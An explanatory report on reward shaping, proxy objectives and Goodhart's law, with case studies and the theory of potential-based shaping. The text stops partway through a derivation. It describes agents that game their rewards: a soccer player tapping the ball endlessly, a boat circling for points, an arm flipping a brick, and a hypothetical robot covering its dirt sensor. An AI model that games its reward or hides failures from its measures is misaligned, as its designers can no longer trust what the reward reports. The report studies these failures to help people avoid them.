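# How progress rewards go wrong: reward shaping, proxy objectives and the soccer robot that only touched the ball

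## Rewards, progress bonuses and proxies

Reward shaping means giving a learning program extra rewards for signs of progress, on top of the reward for the task itself. Designers use it because many tasks give rewards so rarely that an untrained program never earns one. A soccer robot rewarded only for goals may play for a very long time and learn nothing, so its designer adds a small reward for touching the ball. Sometimes the robot then learns to touch the ball over and over and never shoots.

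Progress rewards can go wrong in the same way as other proxies. When people reward a measurable proxy for what they want, the proxy can increase without giving them more of what they want. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and AI researchers call one version of it reward hacking.

### A soccer player as a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent, learns from rewards by trial and error. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes a loop in which the agent picks an action, its environment responds, and the agent uses what it observes to pick the next action. For a simulated soccer player, the state is the situation it faces at a given moment, such as where the ball and the other players are and how fast they are moving. Its actions might be to turn, run or kick. Its policy is the rule it uses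 to choose an action in each state. After every action, a reward function gives the agent a number, such as 1 when the ball crosses the opponents' goal line and 0 otherwise.

The agent tries to maximise the sum of these numbers over time, which is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a goal fifty steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, of its full reward.

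Murphy uses a corridor of three squares to show how the discount factor γ affects an agent's choices. Stepping off the bottom end gives a reward of 1, stepping off the top end gives nothing, and either step ends the episode (one run of the task). The agent starts on the middle square. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and neither step from the middle earns one, so up and down both have a value of 0. If γ is 1, up and down look equally good, because an agent that goes up can turn round and collect the same reward later. If γ is 0.9, going down is worth 0.9 and going up first is worth 0.729, so the agent takes the short way. Murphy treats the choice of γ as the designer's responsibility, just like the choice of reward.

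### Sparse rewards and the bonus for progress

A new agent acts more or less at random, and random play hardly ever scores. If scoring took twenty correct actions in a row, with five actions to choose from each time, a random player would succeed about once in 95 trillion attempts. Real soccer is easier because many different sequences end in a goal, but the problem is similar. Every return is zero until the first goal, so the agent can't use returns to tell which policies are better.

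Murphy calls a reward sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions. The usual simple way to explore is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one perhaps one time in ten, but this helps little while all actions look the same. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that an agent in such tasks needs many steps in the environment before it observes any information about reward.

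Players generally reach the ball before they score, so a human coach would praise a beginner for reaching it, even before the first goal. The coach is using a progress heuristic, a rule of thumb for telling whether the learner is getting closer to succeeding. A designer can turn this heuristic into a shaping bonus F and add it to the original reward r, so that the agent learns from r′ = r + F. Even an agent that moves at random sometimes bumps into the ball, so the bonus gives it something to learn from at the start. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the agent as training on r′ while its designers still judge its performance by r alone.

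A progress bonus works only if the behaviour that maximises the original reward plus the bonus is also good by the original reward alone. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, each touch gives 0.1, γ is 0.99, and a competent attack takes a hundred steps. Discounted to the start of the attack, the goal contributes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A player that taps the ball every second step on the way and then scores collects another 3.19 for the touches, or 3.55 in all. A player that taps the ball every second step forever and never shoots collects more, 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) or about 5.03, because scoring would end the episode and stop the rewards for touches.

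In this example a bonus below about 0.02 per touch would make scoring the better choice again. But that threshold depends on γ and on how quickly the player can tap the ball, and a designer may not know the second of these until the player has learned to do it. Nor is each touch a mistake taken singly. The designer was right that a touch is usually a good sign. What the designer overlooked is that the agent adds touches up. (One particular form of bonus, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies for the original reward unchanged.)

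### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The term comes from animal training. According to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (Fernandez, 2020), it first appeared in "How to Teach Animals", an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, although descriptions of the procedure are older. The trainer rewards successive approximations to the desired behaviour, gradually requiring closer ones. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, Skinner first gave it food for turning slightly towards the spot. He then withheld food until it moved towards the spot, then until it came closer, and finally until its beak touched the spot.

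Fernandez's own experiment used the procedure to train Fauna, a sheep at a Texas petting zoo who avoided people, to stand still for a brush. At first the trainer rewarded her for approaching by walking away, which a frightened sheep values, and later by giving her food. She earned the food for moving towards the trainer, then for standing within three metres, then within one and a half. When the trainer tried to go straight from there to feeding her by hand, she walked off. Smaller steps worked, and by the end she accepted the brush in 29 of 30 trials. One sheep proves little about shaping in general, but the experiment does show how the rewards worked. Fauna had to meet the current standard to earn one, so an approach that had earned food earlier could stop earning it once she had mastered it.

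Machine learning kept the word "shaping" but dropped much of the procedure. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the original ideas were closer to what researchers now call curriculum learning, in which the tasks or standards get progressively harder. Designers who use reward shaping today change the reward function instead. In the classical version, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out, the added function stays fixed throughout learning, so the millionth touch of the ball earns the same bonus as the first. A trainer following Skinner's method would have stopped rewarding touches at about the point when the player could reliably reach the ball.

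Exploration bonuses reward an agent for trying things it has seldom tried, and they shrink as it tries those things more often. But a fixed bonus for touching the ball doesn't shrink unless the designer adds a rule to reduce it.

### Two different faults

So far, the designer wanted goals and the original reward was for scoring them. But the original reward can differ from what the designer wants, so this report uses three terms. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The base reward is the reward that defines the task, before anyone adds a bonus. A proxy reward is any reward that the agent optimises in place of the true objective.

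In the soccer example, the base reward for goals is correct, but adding a bonus for touches makes the total a poor proxy for success. The goal count is still a good measure, so anyone who checks it will see that the player has stopped scoring. The designer can then remove, shrink or redesign the bonus without changing the task statement.

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean room. Cleanliness is hard to write down as a formula, so the designer rewards the robot whenever its dirt sensor reads "clean". The robot can earn this reward by cleaning the room or by covering the sensor. The fault is in the base reward itself, so there is no bonus to remove. A robot that covers its sensor will still score well on the base reward, so someone has to check the room to discover the fault.

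Murphy makes a similar distinction. He discusses misspecified rewards under one heading, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns the whole world into a factory for them. Under a second, he notes that even a correct reward can be too sparse to optimise easily. Under a third, on reward shaping, he presents the soccer player that keeps touching the ball as a hazard of the remedy for sparse rewards. The distinction matters because a fix for one problem may not fix the other. A guarantee that a bonus leaves the best policies for the base reward unchanged is useful in soccer, but under the same guarantee the cleaning robot would still have a reason to cover its sensor.

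The same reward can play different roles, depending on what else the designer rewards and what the designer wants. If the designer drops the reward for goals and rewards only touches, touching the ball becomes the base reward, and a bad one. Goals themselves are a proxy if the designer wants to win matches, since a player rewarded only for scoring has no reason to defend. Careful designers use proxies too. The AI developer OpenAI observed in a post on faulty reward functions that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, so designers end up with imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. It added that this often works well.

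### Goodhart's law

The general principle comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart describes what happened in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog. He accepts that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

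Goodhart drew this lesson at a conference in Sydney that year, in a paper called "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the proceedings in 1976. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He recalls that he meant this as a humorous, throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

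The most quoted version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. She was restating a formulation that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Her wording is snappier than Goodhart's but also more absolute. Goodhart wrote only of a tendency, which fits better with OpenAI's remark that imperfect proxies often work.

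*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes several ways this happens. The soccer robot's designer relied on one such relationship, that players who touch the ball more score more. Learning puts pressure on this relationship because it is a long search for whatever raises the return.

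The mildest kind comes from noise. Suppose a policy's score is its true quality plus random error, and that both follow bell curves of equal width. Policies that score 10 points above average will then be, on average, only 5 points better than average. This happens with every inexact measure, but the high scorer is still a good choice. The ball-touching player illustrates a worse kind, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal, where optimisation moves the system into a region in which the old relationship between the proxy and the objective no longer holds. Touches and goals may well go together in ordinary matches, because the players are all trying to win. But no ordinary match includes a player who stands tapping the ball for ninety minutes, so ordinary matches provide no evidence about such a player.

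The cleaning robot is closer to a cobra effect, a term that comes from a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed the snakes. The incentive creates a reason to act on the measure directly. The robot can do this without intending fraud, because it tries variations in its behaviour and keeps those that increase its reward, including covering its sensor.

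### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define it more formally in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey mainly about language models. They write r* for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and r̃ for the proxy used in training. The proxy is misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from r*. They call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap, and say reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts an agent towards outputs that maximise r̃ while making r* worse.

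The ranking is the more useful of these two ideas. Adding 10 points to every output's proxy score changes the gap by 10 everywhere, but it doesn't change which outputs the agent prefers, so the agent has no new reason to misbehave. The gap does harm when it is uneven enough that a bad outcome scores higher than a good one.

The requirement that real performance get worse is also stricter than ordinary usage. Wang and colleagues have in mind a common pattern in which a higher proxy score goes with real improvement early in training but not later, as the policy produces outputs unlike those the evaluator was trained on. A soccer player that started with random behavior and now only taps the ball may score no fewer goals than it did at the start, when it almost never scored. Most researchers would still call this reward hacking, and the broader definition covers it.

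Goal misgeneralisation is better kept separate from reward hacking, although Wang and colleagues also list it among the synonymous or closely related terms. In reward hacking the agent does what the reward function rewards, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the reward in training may be entirely correct, but the agent learns to pursue something that happened to accompany it. This becomes apparent only when circumstances change.

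## Case reports: the soccer robot, the bicycle and the boat race

Researchers usually tell the story of the ball-touching soccer player as true, often alongside two others, about a bicycle that rode in circles and a racing boat that never finished its race. OpenAI published its own account of the boat, and the bicycle's trainers described their failed attempt in a conference paper. The soccer story, however, comes secondhand and is hard to trace.

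### The soccer player

In the story, a designer gives a soccer robot a reasonable-sounding bonus for touching the ball, and the robot learns to stay beside the ball and touch it over and over instead of playing. In a typical version, given by Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the robot stands next to the ball and vibrates rapidly.

The soccer robot story is usually credited to David Andre and Astro Teller, who built a simulated soccer team in 1998. The 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that introduced potential-based shaping is the source of that credit. Later accounts don't confirm the link to Andre and Teller. Forbes and colleagues cite only Ng, Harada and Russell. Murphy presents the story as a hypothetical, next to the theorem from the 1999 paper, and his player "touches and untouches" the ball. Parr (2024),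 in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, describes an agent that "vibrates" at the ball and never tries to score, but gives no source. The credit may well be right, but these retellings aren't independent evidence for it or for the event itself.

They also leave out most of what a reader needs to judge the case, including the size of the bonus, the learning method, the number of runs and the length of training. Even the word "robot" is doubtful, because if the story comes from Andre and Teller's soccer project, the player was a program in a simulator. On the usual reading, scoring also earned a reward, and the bonus for touching the ball distorted a correct objective. If scoring earned nothing, touching the ball was a badly chosen base reward.

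### Darwin United and its ordered fitness function

Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, describe the team they entered in the simulator league of RoboCup-98, a robot soccer competition held in Paris. Their scoring system rewards getting near the ball and kicking it, but a player gains very little by doing only that. They report no player that got stuck touching the ball.

Most RoboCup teams at the time relied heavily on hand-written strategy, but Andre and Teller wanted to show that a team could evolve from basic actions. They used genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, scores each one for fitness, and builds new programs by recombining and randomly altering those that score well. Each team had eleven programs, one per player. Every tenth of a second, a player's program ran and returned a turn, a dash or a kick.

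Goals alone were too rare to guide evolution. In a longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller compare scoring even once to finding a needle in a haystack. They therefore evaluated each player on six items, listed here from least to most important. Lower fitness is better, as is usual in genetic programming.

| Item | How it works | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the ball | Starts at its maximum and falls if the player moves and then sees the ball from closer than at the start | At most 0.001 |
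| Kicking | Rises if the player keeps passing up chances to kick, and falls if it keeps kicking the ball and seeing it roll away | At most 0.01 |
| Ball position | Rises as the ball spends more time near the team's own goal | At most 0.1 |
| Being "alive" | A penalty unless the player turns at least once and runs forward at least once | At most 1 |
| Goals | One point off for each goal the team scores | At most 10 points off |
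| Result | 10 points for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss | 10 to 40 |

Andre and Teller intended each item to outweigh all the earlier ones combined. Lower fitness is better. A team that only taps the ball, but earns the best possible marks for nearness, kicking and ball position, has a fitness of 30 after a goalless draw. A clumsy team that wins 1–0 with the worst possible marks on those three items does far better, with a fitness of 10 − 1 + 0.111, or 9.111. The most a player can gain from kicking over a whole game is 0.01, a hundredth of the value of one goal.

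The cap on each item matters as much as its small size. The player that earned 0.1 per touch could keep collecting reward for as long as it tapped the ball. In Darwin United, further kicks add nothing once a player has reached the best kicking score. The definition of a kick also helps, because a player's score improves only when the ball rolls just out of kicking range. A player that stood still and vibrated against the ball would earn little. To earn more, it would have to run after the ball, which is at least a step towards dribbling.

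The arithmetic isn't quite as strict as the description. A team that lost 11–10 would get 40 − 10 = 30 for its goals and its result, the same as a team that drew 0–0. Among the smaller items, a large improvement in kicking could outweigh a slight improvement in ball position. But goals come in whole numbers, and a single goal outweighs the most a team can gain from nearness, kicking and ball position combined.

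A series of tests put further pressure on teams to score. Each team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. If it succeeded, it played a team of "kicking posts", players that stay in one place and kick the ball up the field when it comes near. Teams that scored against the posts then played the 1997 champions, from Humboldt University in Germany, and only those that scored again went on to play three games against one another. Teams that failed a test got the worst possible fitness for every game they missed. This is closer to Skinner's procedure than most reward shaping is, because each stage requires more skill than the one before.

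Still, the ordering can protect only against a heuristic that competes with scoring. Until a team in the population scores, selection depends on the small items, and the population could get stuck with teams that kick the ball often but never score. The fitness function would rank a scoring team above them, but evolution would first have to produce one. Andre and Teller made that more likely by giving the first generation simple subroutines for running to the ball and kicking it, which took about two hours to write and which evolution could then change. The ordering also doesn't help if the top item is wrong. For example, a team that won by exploiting a bug in the simulator would get excellent fitness.

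At RoboCup-98, Darwin United won one game, lost one and drew one, and 17 teams placed above it. It drew with the winner of its group, using an offside trap that had evolved in games against the 1997 champions. So at least one project rewarded players for kicking the ball and produced a team that could play soccer. Andre and Teller report no comparison with a different fitness function, so we don't know how much of the team's performance was due to the ordering.

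The pair's stated reason for the ordering is that winning is the only real measure of success, so it should dominate, while the smaller items are there to get the team started. The ordering could also be a lesson from the ball-touching player, especially if that story really does come from the same two people, but they don't give that as their reason.

### The bicycle

The bicycle case has a much better source. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent had to learn both skills at once. A beginner that keeps falling over will almost never reach a distant goal by chance, so it made sense to reward the agent for heading towards the goal.

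In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of what went wrong. At first their agent earned a reward for heading toward the goal and incurred no penalty for heading away. It circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, which Randløv and Alstrøm saw that their reward function encouraged.

If the goal is far away, each lap of such a circle takes the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to it and then the same distance back. The agent was rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalised for moving away, so it could earn the same reward again on every lap. Klassen reduces the problem to a short line of positions where every step carries a penalty of 1 and a step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent can go back and forth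 indefinitely and gain 1 on each round trip.

This is a clear example of a bonus that distorts a correct goal. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the bicycle to ride to the target, and anyone watching could see that it wasn't getting there. The fault was also easy to locate, because the agent received a bonus for moving toward the target but no penalty for moving back away from it.

The circling bicycle was an early attempt that Randløv and Alstrøm went on to improve, and they write that they solved the task. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists riding a bicycle among the successes of reinforcement learning, alongside playing backgammon. People who know only the anecdote may mistake the circling for the outcome of the research.

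Later accounts have also changed the story. Forbes and colleagues describe small circles and a bicycle that earned reward for moving near the goal, whereas the circles in the original account were up to 100 metres across and surrounded the start. In Parr's version, the designer rewards the agent for balancing, and the agent may circle because it can collect that reward indefinitely and because turning towards the goal risks a fall. Parr presents this as a possible pitfall, and it is plausible, but it is a different failure that needs a different fix. A penalty for driving away from the goal would stop the original bicycle from gaining reward by circling, but Parr's bicycle would still earn its reward for staying upright.

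### The boat race

CoastRunners is a computer game in which boats race around a course. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets laid out along the route, not directly for moving along the course. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark that tested learning systems on racing games. The assumption was reasonable, since a person who races normally passes the targets along the way.

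The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

OpenAI reports that the agent scored higher by circling in the lagoon than anyone could by completing the course normally. Circling was therefore the better strategy by the measure OpenAI had chosen, and a more capable learner would have had no reason to leave. More training may help when a learner settles for a mediocre habit because it hasn't yet found anything better, but that wasn't the problem here.

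In OpenAI's boat race experiment, the game's own score was the entire reward, not a bonus added to a reward for finishing. The score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted, which puts the boat in the same class as the cleaning robot that covers its dirt sensor. But the case also resembles reward shaping. The game's makers presumably put targets along the route to draw human players around the course, so the points may have begun as a kind of progress heuristic.

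Later writers classify the case differently. Murphy cites OpenAI's post in his discussion of misspecified rewards, while DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting blocks along the track as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. In the experiment OpenAI describes, those points were the agent's only reward. Removing them would have left the agent with no reward at all, rather than returning it to racing as DeepMind's description implies.

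The remedies OpenAI proposed fit its own account, because they replace or supplement the measure. One was to have the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course. Another was to have people rate the agent's behaviour, and OpenAI thought that very little of this feedback might have been enough. A third was to train the agent on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward from them, since finishing matters in most racing games. But OpenAI warned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where it is serious.

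### The Lego brick

The learner repeats something in all the cases so far, but a progress reward can also fail without repetition. Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on a blue one (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). This takes a long chain of precise movements, so a reward for lifting the brick is an obvious way to help. They measured lifting by the height of the red brick's underside, and the arm learned to turn the brick over, which raised the underside without lifting the brick.

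The measure makes some sense, because stacking a brick on top of another raises its underside to one brick's height above the table. But turning the brick upside down on the table raises its underside to about the same height, and flipping a brick is much easier than stacking it.

The designers wanted the arm to stack the brick, and they used the height of the brick's underside as a sign of progress. But the underside can be high without the arm having lifted the brick. A penalty for undoing progress, the remedy in the bicycle case, would not help here because the arm can flip the brick once and leave it there. The designers had to change what they measured, for example by checking the brick's position relative to the blue one.

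A 2018 report describes a similar fault in another simulated arm, which had to push a block to a target position on a table. Its reward depended on the distance between the block and the target, and the arm learned to move the table instead of the block. Unlike height in the stacking task, distance to the target describes this task almost completely. It omits only the requirement that the table stay where it is, which a human would take for granted.

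### From cases to frequency

The case of the moving table appears in a public catalogue of specification gaming that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, has maintained since 2018. Its entries give the goal the designer intended, what the system did, and the goal the designer specified by mistake. In the boat race entry, the intended goal is to win by moving along the track as quickly as possible, but the boat goes in circles and hits the same blocks repeatedly.

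One good case is enough to show that a failure can happen. The boat race shows that a learner in a racing game won't necessarily race. A detailed report can also reveal the cause, as Randløv and Alstrøm's does by mentioning the missing penalty, so that other designers can check their own rewards for the same gap. The soccer story is weaker evidence because its origin is uncertain and its details are missing, but the arithmetic of an uncapped bonus shows the same danger.

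Krakovna's catalogue can't show how often progress rewards fail, because it lists only failures. Fifty entries could mean fifty failures among a hundred reward functions or among a million. Darwin United used a bonus for kicking the ball, the same sort of heuristic as the one in the soccer story, and the team played respectably, so a list of failures has no reason to include it.

Selection also works in the other direction. A failure reaches the catalogue only if someone notices it, writes it down rather than just correcting it, and publishes it where others will find it. If Randløv and Alstrøm had left their first experiments out of their paper, nobody would know about the circles. Many designers presumably leave out a bad reward that they fixed in an afternoon. Faults that are hard to see are even less likely to be included. A boat that is on fire and going the wrong way attracts attention,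 but an agent that performs slightly worse because of a badly chosen bonus may just look mediocre. The catalogue therefore favours failures that are visible and funny, and its length is no guide to whether the true number is higher or lower than people would guess.

Retellings also make cases harder to count, because Krakovna, DeepMind, Murphy, and Forbes and colleagues all refer to the same boat experiment. Forbes and colleagues say that the agent learned to crash repeatedly into obstacles, although by OpenAI's account it earned its points from targets and the crashes were a side effect. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems, lists the timing of the boat's risk as "post-deployment", even though OpenAI was training the agent on a video game for its own research.

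Krakovna's format can also make the two faults hard to tell apart. Each entry lists a goal that the designer misspecified, so a correct goal with a badly designed bonus can look much the same as a goal that was wrong from the start. To find out which fault occurred, a reader has to check the original report for what else earned a reward. This is easy for the bicycle and the boat, but the later accounts of the soccer player don't show which fault it was.

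To estimate how often progress rewards fail, a researcher would need a set of reward functions chosen before their results were known. The researcher would train agents on all of them and calculate the share that failed, counting the cases in which the agent learned the intended task.

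## Theory of shaping: when a progress bonus changes the best policy

A progress bonus does harm when collecting it earns more reward than finishing the task. For the soccer player that only touches the ball, a little algebra gives the exact bonus size at which this happens. Similar algebra leads to a fix, potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999.

### How large a bonus is too large

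Take the earlier example again, with a goal that pays 1 and ends the episode, γ at 0.99 and a touch possible every second step, but let each touch earn b. A player that touches the ball at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on forever, and never shoots, has a return of

b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b/(1 − γ²).

For b = 0.05 this is about 2.51. Another player dribbles towards the goal, touching the ball just as often, and scores at step 20. Its ten touches are worth 0.46 and the goal, discounted by 0.99²⁰, is worth 0.82, so its return is about 1.28, less than if it had kept touching the ball and never scored.

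One might expect distance to matter, so that a player right in front of the goal ought to shoot. But the two players earn exactly the same until the goal at step T. From then on the scorer gets 1, and the other player gets an endless series of touches, which at that moment is worth b/(1 − γ²). The gap between their returns is therefore

γᵀ × [b/(1 − γ²) − 1].

Distance affects the gap only through γᵀ, which can change its size but not its sign. The threshold of about 0.02 given earlier is 1 − γ², or 0.0199. With a bonus above that, never scoring is the better policy even for a player one kick away from an open goal. The threshold falls as γ rises, to about 0.002 at γ = 0.999, so raising γ to make the player more patient may put a previously acceptable bonus above it.

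A bonus below the threshold can still change how the player scores. Suppose the player could also score at step 18 with a single long kick. If only goals count, the long kick is slightly better than the dribble, at 0.83 compared with 0.82. With a bonus of 0.01 per touch, the dribble is worth 0.91 and the long kick 0.84. The bonus has to fall to about 0.002 before the long kick is better again.

Endless tapping is a reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. Each time the player lets the ball roll free and touches it again, it ends up in the same state with another b. The bicycle that rode in circles was also in a reward cycle. The slow dribble is a milder fault because it ends in a goal, but it has the same cause. Some routes collect more bonus than others, and this affects which route the player chooses.

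### Paying the bonus back

Ng, Harada and Russell's repair is to make the player return the bonus when it gives up the progress. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which usually estimates how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A rise in potential adds to the reward and a fall subtracts from it. For the soccer player, let Φ be 0.05 while it is in contact with the ball and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the ball adds 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 0.05, which is 0.0495 after one step of discounting, so the touch adds nothing overall. Staying in contact forever also adds nothing overall, because each step in contact subtracts 0.05 − 0.0495 = 0.0005, and the discounted sum of these penalties is 0.0495.

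The table gives the returns of the three policies for a player that starts away from the ball.

| Policy | Goals only | 0.01 per touch | 0.05 per touch | Potential of 0.05 for contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap the ball forever | 0 | 0.50 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Dribble and score at step 20 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| Score at step 18 with one long kick | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Each flat bonus makes a different policy the best one, while the potential leaves the long kick in first place. This holds for any potential and any task that meets a few conditions. To see why, take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted bonuses:

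[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this telescoping. After T steps all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. The bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), which the player can't influence because s₀ is its starting state. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so a policy is best for the shaped reward exactly when it is best for the base reward.

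All policies keep the same ranking under the shaped reward as under the base reward, with the same margins between them. As Klassen notes, a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal for the base reward too. This matters in practice because learners rarely find the exact optimum.

On Klassen's short line of positions, a step forward earned an extra 3, and a player could profit by going back and forth. Without discounting, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 remove that profit. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3. Each step also carries a penalty of 1, so the step forward gains 2 and the step back loses 4. The round trip therefore loses 2, the same as it would with no bonus.

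With discounting, an agent can earn a positive bonus by cycling, but no more than it would earn by doing anything else. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes this point to correct a claim sometimes used to explain the theorem, that a cycle earns no bonus. Suppose the potential is −10 in every state where play continues and 0 once the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step that continues play earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, so an agent that walks in circles forever collects a discounted total of 0.1/0.01 = 10. An agent that ends the episode immediately also collects 10.

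### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, but it applies only to a designer who knows neither how the environment responds to actions nor what the base reward is. Such a designer can safely multiply all the rewards by a positive number or add a potential-based bonus. Any other bonus on moves between states makes a worse policy look best in at least one task.

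From any state s, an agent could end the episode at once, or move to another state s′ and end it there. If both routes earn the same total discounted bonus for every pair of states, the bonus has the potential-based form, with Φ(s) equal to minus the bonus for ending at s. If the totals differ for some pair, say 0.3 for one route and 0.1 for the other, then in some possible task the route with the smaller bonus earns 0.1 more base reward, and adding the bonus makes the agent prefer the worse route.

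A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. A flat 0.001 per touch, for example, leaves the long kick as the soccer player's best option. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that such harmless bonuses exist in every non-trivial environment. But a designer has to know a good deal about the task to recognise them. Checking the 0.001 bonus requires knowing how fast the player can tap the ball and how it can score, and the designer may be using reinforcement learning precisely because nobody knows these things.

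### Where the cancellation can fail

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the bonus must use the same discount factor as the learner. A designer might well use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. The soccer player then gains the full potential on reaching the ball and loses it one step later, when the loss is discounted by 1 percent, so each touch yields a net gain of one hundredth of the potential. This is negligible for a potential of 0.05, but for a potential of 2 it is 0.02 per touch, just above the threshold of 0.0199, and tapping the ball forever is once again better than scoring.

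The potential must also stay within fixed bounds. If it grew without limit along some path, γᵀΦ(s_T) might not shrink to zero, and a policy could gain by following that path. A fixed potential always meets this condition in a task with finitely many states.

The end of an episode causes more trouble in practice. When an episode stops after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) has not shrunk to zero, and its size depends on the agent's final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the agent receives a shaped reward of 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore chooses the wrong end state whenever γ is greater than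 10/99, or about 0.1, and nearly every discount factor used in practice is far above that.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus on the last step, but he now shows that this doesn't work, because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. The reliable remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out, so that the agent loses on its last step whatever potential it has built up. If Φ measures how close the ball is to the opponents' goal and a match ends after a fixed time, a player trained without this rule is rewarded for having the ball upfield at the final whistle, whether or not it can score. A state needs a potential of zero only when play stops there, and can otherwise keep its usual value.

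Soccer also has many players, and several of them may be learning at once. The best policy for one then depends on what the others do, so the guarantee applies instead to Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko explain that potential-based shaping neither creates nor removes such equilibria, but it can change which one the players settle on. This change can matter a great deal to the team if one equilibrium is much better than another.

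### A potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note dating from 2003, showed that shaping with a potential has the same effect on a learner as changing its initial value estimates. The proof concerns Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step, the learner moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

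Take two learners with the same experiences. One receives the potential-based bonus. The other receives no bonus, but Φ(s) is added to all its estimates for state s before learning starts. For the first learner, the gap between target and estimate is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

For the second learner, whose entries are all higher by the potential, the gap is

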